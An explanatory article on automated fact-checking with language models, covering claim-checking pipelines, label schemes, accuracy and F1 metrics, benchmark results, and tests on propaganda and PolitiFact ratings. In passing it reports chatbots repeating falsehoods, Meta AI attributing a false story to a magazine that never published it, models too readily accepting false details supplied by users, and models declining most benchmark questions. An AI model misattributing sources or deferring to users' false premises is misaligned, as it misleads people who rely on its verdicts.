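# Automated fact-checking with language models: how accurate the verdicts are, how well confidence tracks accuracy, and what happens when a claim needs research

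## How does a language model check a claim, and how is it scored?

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim is true. A *claim* is a statement that someone could in principle check against evidence, and a *verdict* is the label a checker gives it, such as "supported" or "refuted". Researchers began proposing such tools for journalists in the early 2010s. Most current systems rely on large language models, programs that have learned to read and write prose from huge amounts of text. Researchers score a system by comparing its verdicts with *reference labels*, the verdicts that people gave to the same claims.

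Fact-checking organisations mostly treat AI as a research aid. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries, found that 53.3% had integrated AI tools into their work. Research and information gathering was among the uses for 77.4%. Only 5.8% expected AI to take the lead in their work over the next three years.

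Members of the public often ask chatbots for a verdict. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports a research estimate that users of X made almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, and that about a third of those users ask a chatbot how reliable a news source is.

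Platforms publish machine-written checks too. In X's Community Notes, users write corrective notes that appear only if raters who usually disagree find them helpful. X opened the system to automated writers in July 2025. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

### From a post to a verdict

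*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its checker, HerO 2, with the claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. HerO 2 came second in a 2025 contest for fact-checking systems built on openly available models.

Claims online are seldom tidy sentences. One may be a picture of the letter with a joke above it, which a person or program has to turn into a statement that stands on its own. The statement also has to be checkable. *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, the rulebook of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, restricts checks to statements rooted in a verifiable fact and excludes opinions. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) also dropped opinions and predictions from *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of real claims on which much later research relies. They had people add missing context, because nobody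 can check "we have 21 million unemployed" without knowing who "we" are. The Connery claim is checkable because it names two people and a document that either exists or does not.

Next, to find evidence, HerO 2 has a language model write imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim, then fetches the ten documents that most resemble them. It searches with these articles instead of the claim itself, presumably because a fact-check shares more vocabulary with good evidence than a one-line claim does. One of the documents describes an image of a supposed 1998 letter that spread online in June 2011. The letter came from Scoopertino, a website that publishes made-up news about Apple. A second model condenses each document to a paragraph, writes a question relevant to the claim, and rewrites the paragraph as an answer. For this document, the question is whether the letter was genuine, and the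 answer is that it was satire.

A third model then receives the claim with ten such question-and-answer pairs and picks a verdict. Here the evidence points to "refuted". The claim's wording matters a good deal at this step. The Scoopertino story doesn't rule out that Connery turned Apple down in some other way, so a claim that left out the letter would have been much harder to refute.

At this stage, developers use plain-language instructions to try to keep the model to the evidence. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) describes a checking tool for academic search whose model is instructed to judge each claim only from the supplied snippets, not to treat missing evidence as contradiction, and not to cite any document absent from the snippets. These instructions are meant to prevent known errors, since a model may otherwise fill a gap from memory, call an unproven claim false,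 or invent a source.

The last step is the explanation, which in most research systems is a short justification beside the label. Community Notes publishes only the explanation, with no label. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an automated note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. X offered it only posts that enough users had flagged as potentially misleading. The program searched the web and X, decided whether it had enough evidence to justify a note, wrote the note, ran quality filters and posted the result. It published 1,614 notes. Because the notes had no labels to check against a reference, Li and Bakker measured how helpful raters found them, not how accurate they were.

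### Where the evidence comes from

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical design as two modules. A retriever picks the most relevant documents from a collection, and a verifier predicts the label from the claim and those documents. Systems differ most in what the retriever searches.

Some systems use *closed-book checking*, in which the model has no retriever and judges the claim from what it learned in training. This is fast and cheap to run, but the model has no information about events after its training data end and no document to show the reader.

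With live web search, the model queries a search engine when it receives a claim. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes such a system, built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The system plans its queries, runs them through Google and summarises only the useful articles. It then merges the summaries into one analysis and searches again if information is still missing. Finally, it gives a verdict and a justification.

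Retrieval from a curated collection follows much the same steps, except that someone has gathered the documents beforehand. AVeriTeC comes with a collection of roughly 1,000 web articles for each claim, and HerO 2 searches only that collection.

How much a good test result shows also depends on where the system searches for evidence. A live search can find a professional fact-check of the claim being tested, in which case the system has copied the answer. Putta and colleagues blocked their own system from retrieving anything published after the date of the claim. They could not do this for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, when it used OpenAI's search tool, and it often retrieved the fact-checks that the dataset's claims came from. A curated collection avoids this problem and lets other researchers repeat the test on the same documents. But it also includes the evidence that human annotators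 used, so it contains the answer for most claims, whereas the open web may not contain the answer for a new claim.

Closed-book tests also leak answers, but less visibly. The newest claims in AVeriTeC date from December 2021, so the training data for any later model may include the published fact-checks, and the model may get a verdict right by recalling it.

### The labels

A verdict is only as informative as the set of labels it comes from. Four schemes recur in the research.

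| Scheme | Labels | Place for a misleading or partly true claim | Place for a claim without enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | true; false | none | none |
| FEVER | supported; refuted; not enough info | none | not enough info |
| AVeriTeC | supported; refuted; not enough evidence; conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | not enough evidence |
| PolitiFact | true; mostly true; half true; mostly false; false; pants on fire | mostly true, half true or mostly false | none |

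The three-label scheme comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a large dataset of claims about the contents of Wikipedia. Its labels describe how a claim relates to the evidence, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is true. For example, Thorne and colleagues compare the claim "Shakira is Canadian" with a sentence that calls her a Colombian singer. Most readers would call the claim false, but a model that gave that answer would be marked wrong. The correct label is "not enough info", because a person can hold two citizenships. Annotators were told to choose "refuted" only if the evidence was more explicit, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship.

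AVeriTeC's fourth label applies when credible sources disagree about a claim. It also applies when the sources agree and the claim is technically true but misleads by omitting important context. A system can therefore earn the same credit for detecting either problem.

PolitiFact's six ratings grade the statement itself. PolitiFact defines a "half true" statement as one that is partially accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context, and a "mostly false" statement as one that has some element of truth but ignores critical facts that would give a different impression. The only difference between "false" and "pants on fire" is that a "pants on fire" statement is also ridiculous. Choosing between neighbouring ratings takes editorial judgement, and researchers who reduce the six ratings to true and false have to decide how to classify "half true".

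Accuracy figures from different labeling schemes are not directly comparable, because random guessing is right half the time with two labels, a quarter of the time with AVeriTeC's four and a sixth of the time with PolitiFact's six.

### How FEVER and AVeriTeC came about

For FEVER, Thorne and colleagues sampled sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and had annotators use them to write short claims, each about a single fact. The annotators then altered the claims by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping one name or relation for another, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each claim and marked the Wikipedia sentences that settled it. They were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. This produced 185,445 claims, far more than earlier collections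 had, but nobody had made these claims in earnest. Many annotators had negated claims simply by adding "not", and the team redesigned the interface to discourage this, without full success. *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) recounts a 2019 finding by Schuster and colleagues that negation was so strongly associated with the label "refuted" that a system given only the claim did as well as one also given the evidence.

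AVeriTeC was built in response to such artificial claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues began with 8,000 articles by professional fact-checkers, and one annotator extracted the central claim from each usable article. Another broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answered them from web pages, using a search tool that was meant to show only pages older than the claim. A further annotator, who never saw the article, gave a second verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and if they still differed, the team dropped the claim. The finished dataset has 4,568 claims from 50 organisations. About 60% of them are refuted, because journalists tend to pick false or misleading claims to check.

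Dropping the disputed claims made the reference labels cleaner, but it probably also removed some of the hardest cases. People still disagreed about some of the claims that remained. When new annotators relabeled 100 of them, agreement was 0.503 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Schlichtkrull and colleagues prefer a variant that suits lopsided data better, which gives 0.619 for the same claims. FEVER's annotators had reached 0.684 on Fleiss's kappa. So some of the verdicts counted as errors on AVeriTeC are ones that a second careful person might also have given.

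### The scores

*Accuracy* is the share of claims on which the verdict matches the reference label. A useless system can still have high accuracy when one label is much more common than the others.

If 90 of 100 claims are false and 10 are true, a system that calls every claim false has an accuracy of 90%. Scoring each label separately shows that it misses every true claim. *Precision* for a label is the share of the system's uses of that label that are correct. *Recall* is the share of the claims belonging to that label that the system identifies. For "false", precision is 90 out of 100, or 0.90, and recall is 90 out of 90, or 1. For "true", recall is 0 out of 10, or 0. Precision for "true" is undefined because the system never uses the label, and by convention it counts as 0.

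*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the recalls: (1 + 0) / 2, or 50%, exactly what a coin would get.

The *F1* score combines precision *P* and recall *R* for one label:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is close to the lower of precision and recall when they are far apart, so a system cannot make up for poor recall with high precision. For "false" it is 2 × 0.90 × 1 / 1.90, or about 0.95, and for "true" it is 0. *Macro F1* is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Here it is about 0.47.

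Now compare a system that finds 8 of the 10 true claims, at the price of calling 9 of the 90 false claims true.

| | Calls everything false | Finds 8 of 10 true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

By accuracy the useless system wins. (Some papers average the precisions and the recalls first and compute a single F1 from the two averages. That would give the better system 0.78, so figures from different papers can differ slightly for no interesting reason.)

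Real datasets are imbalanced enough that accuracy and macro F1 can differ widely. In AVeriTeC's 500-claim development set, 61.0% of the claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would be 61.0% accurate, with a macro F1 of about 0.19. In a comparison by Putta and colleagues, GPT-4o without evidence was less accurate than that program on the same claims, at 53.2%. Usmanova and colleagues warn that imbalance can push accuracy and macro F1 up to 20 points apart for a single model, and the gap is sometimes wider. When Yoon and colleagues compared three models for the verdict step of HerO 2, accuracy ranged from 0.588 to 0.692, while F1, evidently the macro version, ranged only from 0.382 to 0.385. They chose the most accurate model because the contest rewarded accuracy.

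A quarter of the macro F1 score depends on claims labelled "not enough evidence". That development set has only 35 of them, so a handful of changed verdicts can move the score noticeably.

A system can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, so both datasets have a stricter score that checks the evidence too. Thorne and colleagues' first system, a simple pipeline that predates large language models, gave the right label for 50.91% of FEVER's test claims. The figure fell to 31.87% when "supported" and "refuted" verdicts also had to come with the right evidence. The AVeriTeC contest credits a verdict only if the retrieved evidence matches the annotators' evidence closely enough. None of these scores accounts for how sure the system was of its verdict, as measures of calibration do.

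## How accurate are the verdicts on simple factual claims?

A simple claim makes one statement, its truth doesn't change over time, and plenty of sources document it. People who build tests of factual knowledge follow similar rules. Every question in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of what models remember from training, must have exactly one correct answer, and that answer must be stable over time. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also allows facts that change if the question specifies a date ("Who was the US president in 1995?"). Its answers must appear in Wikipedia.

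Strong models rarely misjudge short true/false claims. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026), GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, judged 96.8% to 97.9% of 95 such claims correctly when it had to answer every one. The two figures differ by one claim, and 92 correct out of 95 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 91% to 99%.

The larger tests mostly use questions instead of claims. Questions are harder in one respect, because a guess at someone's date of birth is almost never right. Some of the evidence below suggests that, contrary to what one would expect, a model can supply the correct date and still fail to reject a wrong one.

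### Short questions

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, in late 2024. Two people had independently found a source for each answer. GPT-4o scored below 40%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*. The questions are simple in form, but most of the facts are obscure. For example, 119 questions are about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and looking for sources that disagreed. The check for disagreement eliminated 145 of the 1,218 questions that remained at that point, about one in eight, because they were ambiguous or had a reference answer that other sources contradicted. For numerical questions, the team replaced exact answers with acceptable ranges, which raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4.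 They also favoured questions that three leading models had all got wrong, so the scores are low by design and don't measure accuracy on everyday facts.

Closed-book scores have still risen quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the original comparison in September 2025 with 55.3% correct. By December, Google DeepMind (2025) had reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Some models score badly because they decline to answer. In the tests by Haas and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions. It was right on 54.1% of those, almost as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on only 19.2% of the whole set. (The benchmark's official score, 28.3 for Claude Opus 4, combines these two percentages. It is also called F1, but it differs from the F1 that combines precision and recall for a label.) In *SimpleQA Verified*, its independent run of the same test, Epoch AI now tells models that the test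 is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Before it added this instruction in August 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Epoch AI retired the older scores, which had partly measured willingness to guess.

The most recent figures come from a different benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, so a model that is right and wrong equally often gets 0. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0 at its launch in November 2025. Within a year, the company dropped many of the questions because they had become too easy. On the harder version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience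 v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67.

If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, those two numbers imply that Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the remaining 9% or so. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this proportion the hallucination rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third lowest at 8%. A model can keep its rate low by declining nearly every question, so the rate has to be read alongside accuracy.

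Most of this difficulty disappears when models can search. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect performance on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools. This is encouraging for checking obscure but documented facts, though the benchmark's questions and answers are public, so a search could find the published answers.

### Facts a few hours old

Recent events are a better test of search because no model can have learned them in training. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put 2,100 questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. The questions had five possible answers each and came from BBC stories published the same day in six languages.

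| Model | Date of test | Test | Search | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | SimpleQA Verified, 1,000 questions | no | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | SimpleQA Verified | no | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | September 2025 | SimpleQA Verified | no | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | SimpleQA Verified | no | 72.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | late 2026 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | no | 79% |
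| GPT-5 | February 2026 | same-day news, 2,100 questions | yes | 85.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | February 2026 | same-day news | yes | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | February 2026 | same-day news | yes | 95.6% |

The answer options inflate the news scores. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated one day's questions in April 2026 without the options, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. With the options but without search, the chatbots were right 51% to 61% of the time. Random guessing would have given 20%, so they must have relied a good deal on background knowledge and on ruling out implausible options. Checking a claim falls somewhere between the two formats, because a claim supplies one candidate answer but no alternatives to compare it with.

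The no-search result also shows how fast a closed-book checker goes out of date. With search, confusion about time accounted for only 27 of the 1,497 errors, but every question stated the day's date, which ordinary users seldom do. Documentation mattered more, with accuracy at 79% on questions in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other five languages.

### Splitting a long text into single facts

A chatbot's answer or a news article may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so one verdict on the whole thing isn't much use. The usual solution is to have a language model split the text into short statements, each with a single fact, and check them one by one.

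FActScore, published in 2023, established the method. It compares each fact with a knowledge source such as Wikipedia, and the text's score is a simple proportion:

score = supported facts / all facts

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) points out that researchers have typically applied this score to narrow tasks such as short biographies. Wikipedia covers those well, and the facts in them are easy to separate. The score is also easy to inflate, because a text with only one safe fact gets 100%.

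SAFE, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, uses a language model to check the individual facts in a text. The model rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own and discards any that are irrelevant to the question. It then runs a series of Google searches on each remaining fact and decides whether the results support it. The researchers also added a measure of recall, which gives a text full marks only if it contains a chosen number of supported facts. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76.

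The rewriting step is there because splitting a text into separate facts can change what it asserts. For example, this sentence about the letter from the previous section is accurate: "A satirical website published a letter in which Sean Connery refused to appear in an Apple commercial." A careless split produces two facts, that a satirical website published a letter and that Connery refused to appear in an Apple commercial. The second fact no longer mentions that the refusal was in the satirical letter, so a checker would rightly mark it unsupported. Splitting can also hide an error. A biography that mixes up two people with the same name may get a perfect score, because every fact in it can be true of one or the other.

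VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable statements, using the neighbouring sentences for context. This keeps opinions and advice out of the count, unlike FActScore's method of splitting everything. However, rewriting statements can't remove the trade-off that adding context also adds facts, so a single wrong detail can get a mostly correct statement marked false.

Newer evaluations often compare a text with its own sources instead of with Wikipedia or the open web. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis did this for Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. About one in nine claims had no support in the cited pages, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Only a small fraction of these were fabrications, and the rest lacked citations, so the figure measures sourcing more than truth.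 Some tests have also stopped averaging accuracy across claims. In a benchmark of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, a piece of work gets no credit if it contains even one material hallucination, however many other facts are correct. This seems closer to how a reader would treat a legal memo.

### Chatbots, search engines and foreign propaganda

NPR ran its own experiment with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each one, researchers wrote a neutral question, along the lines of "did this happen?", and a leading question that assumed the falsehood was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, and the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

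In mid-July 2026, the researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and to four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex). NPR then compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact-checks. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately in the body and reach the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these counted as a complete failure, and one that did only some counted as muddled. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically.

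In the test reported in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), chatbots debunked propaganda narratives about three-quarters of the time. The narratives went unchallenged in 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) and 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%). The remaining chatbot answers, roughly 30, were muddled. In one, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and the answer didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that Meta AI could find no official confirmation.

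The comparison is less certain than the percentages suggest. If all the answers were independent, the eight-point gap would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 16 points. The real interval is wider because the answers all derive from 15 narratives, and a chatbot that is misled by one version of a question may well be misled by the other. The two failure standards also leave the reader with different amounts of work, since a search page passes even if the reader has to pick out a single sound link among several false ones.

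AI summaries above the search results did worse than either. They debunked most of the narratives but left them unchallenged more often than ordinary links did. NPR doesn't explain why, but part of the reason is which search engines produced the summaries. Google showed one for 27 of the 30 questions, and most of those debunked the narrative. The other 35 of the 62 summaries came from Bing, whose summaries mostly failed to do so, and DuckDuckGo, whose success rate was between the other two. The poor average therefore doesn't show that every summary is unreliable.

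The way summaries are made may also matter. Microsoft told NPR that its answers are based on search results, and if those are bad, the summary probably will be too. A chatbot can do more to flag doubtful sources. When asked about a petition in Taiwan, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Google says its Overviews can run several related searches, which might be why they did better than Bing's. The experiment didn't vary any of these factors, so these explanations are guesses.

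Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still offered useful context. The first objection has some merit, since the test measured how the tools handle propaganda rather than typical queries. Still, the results are consistent with NewsGuard's other work. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, found that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive.

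Results were worse a year earlier. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, up from 18% in August 2024. Over the same period, the chatbots gained live search and their refusal rate fell from 31% to zero. The audits used different falsehoods, so we can't tell from them how much chatbots have improved since.

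### Has the model seen the answer before?

As with AVeriTeC, a model may score high on any of these tests only because the answers were already in its training data or online. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a small open model called Pythia-1.4B completed all 20 biographical facts in a set correctly, beating larger models that far outperformed it on hard trivia. The researchers attributed this to overlap with its training text and excluded the result. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) notes evidence of contamination in TruthfulQA, an older test built around popular misconceptions. Epoch AI suspects that contamination also affected Qwen3-Max-Instruct's score on SimpleQA Verified.

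Leaked questions are not a major reason for the high scores on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis keeps some of the questions private, and across 86 models the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Models may still have memorised the facts themselves, which is what a recall test is supposed to measure, but a high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can check a claim nobody has checked yet.

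The propaganda test is open to that objection, since NewsGuard had fact-checked all 15 narratives before anyone questioned a chatbot about them. If those checks or similar ones were online, the chatbots only needed to find them. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers have tried to measure how much existing fact-checks help. Abu-Fadel reports that the models they tested rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that none had. Some of the gap may be because fact-checkers choose prominent claims that are relatively easy to refute. Even so, 76% is probably the better guide to how often a chatbot will reject a new falsehood.

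Chatbots may be worse at catching small falsehoods than propaganda. Suzgun and colleagues wrote questions about real news events and subtly altered one of the facts each question assumed, as a user with a faulty memory might. No fact-checker would have written about these errors. Models that scored 88% to 96% on the accurate questions scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Few chatbots fell for false assumptions in the NPR test, which used propaganda. A likely reason for the difference is that fact-checkers had already debunked the propaganda, although propaganda is also easier to notice than a wrong detail.

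### True claims and false ones

None of the propaganda tests can show whether chatbots are fair to true claims, because every narrative in them was false.

In an early experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a language model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines but also labelled some true ones false. That model is now several generations old, and newer ones may no longer mislabel true headlines.

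The altered news questions point to the opposite bias, because the models too readily accepted what the user had told them. Detecting a false assumption and answering correctly also turned out to be partly separate skills. The model that detected the most false assumptions, 80%, came second in overall accuracy on these questions, behind one that detected only 59% but was better at finding the right source. The direction of a model's errors therefore seems to depend on how the claim is presented. Models tend to reject claims more readily when they are headlines submitted for checking than when they are details within a question. Measuring this imbalance properly would require pairing each true claim with a false version that differs in one detail and presenting both in the same way.

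## Why does accuracy fall on nuanced claims?

A *nuanced claim* is partly true, misleading by omission, or dependent on definitions or context. The verdict depends on how much weight each part deserves as well as on the facts, so a checker can know every relevant fact and still get the verdict wrong. Without search, models from 2024 and early 2025 matched PolitiFact's ratings, which have six levels, less than half the time. The models' mistakes probably account for most of that shortfall, but professional fact-checkers also disagree about degrees of truth, so some of the mismatches come from the reference labels.

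### Five kinds of nuance

**Half-truths.** As president, Donald Trump claimed to have "won awards on environmental protection", based on an award he had received personally for giving away land in New York State on which he hadn't built a golf course. PolitiFact rated the claim half true, but the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker gave it four Pinocchios, its rating for "whoppers" (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023, *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*). Both organisations knew about the award but disagreed about how far it supported the claim.

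Some claims mislead by leaving out context. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for an e-census in 2023. The claim omits that the government would provide the gadgets, so nobody had to buy one. A system that searches for documents resembling the claim may miss this, because many of those documents will simply confirm the claim, and the system needs to look for information the claim doesn't mention.

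Models tend to miss misleading omissions. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested models that take both text and images as input, using news previews, some of which misled by leaving something out. General-purpose models tended to call previews harmless and often missed the subtler omissions. Models that reason step by step caught more of them, but also treated minor, innocent inconsistencies as signs of deception, which sharply reduced their precision.

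**Selective statistics.** *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) lists a claim by Senator Bernie Sanders that the United States spends almost three times as much per person on health care as the United Kingdom, and 50% more than France. PolitiFact rated the claim "half true" in December 2022. Anyone can redo the calculation, but the result depends on the year, the method of currency conversion and what counts as health spending. A speaker can also pick countries that make the gap look large.

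*Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes one way to detect cherry-picking. The system compares pieces of evidence in pairs and flags a pair if both describe the same kind of relation but with opposite outcomes. For example, one passage links mass testing to tracing infections, and another links it to needlessly keeping people from work. This method can reveal conflicts within the retrieved evidence, but not a statistic the system never found.

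Fact-checkers can reach different verdicts when a claim turns on a vague term. In a 2014 column, the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. People later claimed that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes, another American fact-checking site, took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim mostly true. PolitiFact argued that the word could cover any American and rated it mostly false. (Illegal immigrants have no US citizenship to lose, which seems to favour PolitiFact's reading.) *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes the case.

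**Causal claims.** In 2017, a *New York Times* editorial stated that a political map circulated by Sarah Palin's political action committee had incited the shooting of the congresswoman Gabby Giffords. The map existed and the shooting happened, so the verdict depends on whether one incited the other. The newspaper issued a correction because nobody had established that link, and PolitiFact rated the claim false. A FEVER annotator might well have chosen "not enough info", since a lack of evidence for a cause doesn't prove that there was none. In a test by Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (*Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*), a Llama model also answered "false" when given web evidence that included a report of the correction.

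### Six ratings, 15 models

DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested how well 15 models could reproduce PolitiFact's ratings. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek and were released between July 2024 and March 2025. The researchers downloaded PolitiFact's full archive from its launch in 2007 to October 2024 and sampled half the claims from each year. They tested the standard models on this sample, which came to 12,275 claims after technical failures. They tested the models with reasoning or search on a subset of 6,137 because those models cost more to run.

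Each model received a claim, the name of whoever made it and definitions of the six ratings. It could also answer "not enough information". All macro F1 scores below are for the smaller set of claims.

| Model | Closed-book | With web search | With summaries of PolitiFact articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
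| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |

The closed-book scores are very low. The smallest Llama model did slightly worse than picking one of the six ratings at random, which would give a macro F1 of about 0.16 on these claims. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's rating 27% of the time. Always answering "false" would have matched it 31% of the time, though with a macro F1 of only 0.08. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because an answer of "not enough information" apparently counts as a miss.

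Reasoning helped a little. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had the best closed-book score. The reasoning models that beat their standard counterparts did so by an average of 0.06, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The gains from search varied widely between models, so DeVerna and colleagues' description of them as moderate doesn't fit every model. GPT-4o gained 0.50, while both Gemini models that could search did worse with search than without it. These two cited a web page in only 14 of more than 12,000 answers, so they may have made little use of their search results.

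For the last column, DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, condense each PolitiFact article into a paragraph. They stored 24,451 of these summaries in a database and gave the models the six most similar to each claim. Macro F1 rose by 233% on average. GPT-4o with both search and summaries scored highest, at 0.92.

### Did the models weigh the evidence or copy the verdict?

DeVerna and colleagues conclude from these results that the models are limited by access to the right information, not by their reasoning about it. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and 98% of the time the six summaries supplied included the one for the claim being tested. A model could therefore score about 0.9 by finding the matching summary and copying the verdict.

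The scores for individual ratings suggest that this is largely what happened. With search and summaries, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.97 on claims rated half true and 0.91 on claims rated false. If it had been weighing the evidence, the half-true claims should have been harder. It did worst on claims rated "pants on fire" (0.78), probably because it called many of them merely "false".

Copying probably also accounts for some of the gain from search. GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim in 46% of its answers, and in 72% of the answers that had any link. Looking up an existing fact-check is useful because politicians and social media users repeat themselves, but it doesn't show how well a model would judge a half-truth that no one has checked.

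To separate reasoning from lookup, researchers could give the models PolitiFact's evidence without its conclusion. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes a dataset prepared in roughly this way. Its annotators deleted the "Our Ruling" section from PolitiFact articles, because it often states the judgement outright, and cut conclusions that repeated earlier material. The model would still benefit from a reporter's decision about which facts matter, which is a large part of judging a half-truth.

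DeVerna and colleagues also suggest that fact-checking may not improve automatically as models become more capable. Their data provide little evidence on this, because all 15 models came out within about eight months of each other. The paper's final version came out in July 2026, 16 months after the newest of them. Closed-book recall of simple facts has improved a great deal since those models were released, so the scores in the table are probably too low for current models. It's unclear by how much, because better recall doesn't determine how much an omission should count.

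### The politics of the cited sources

DeVerna and colleagues analysed which websites the GPT search models cited. (The Gemini models cited too few to analyse.) The GPT models cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news outlets and government sites. The researchers measured each site's political leaning by who had shared its links on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, on a scale from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans).

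The citations leaned left, peaking at −0.3, which is PolitiFact's own score. The lean remained when the researchers left PolitiFact out. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that NewsGuard considers almost 99% of the sources generally credible.

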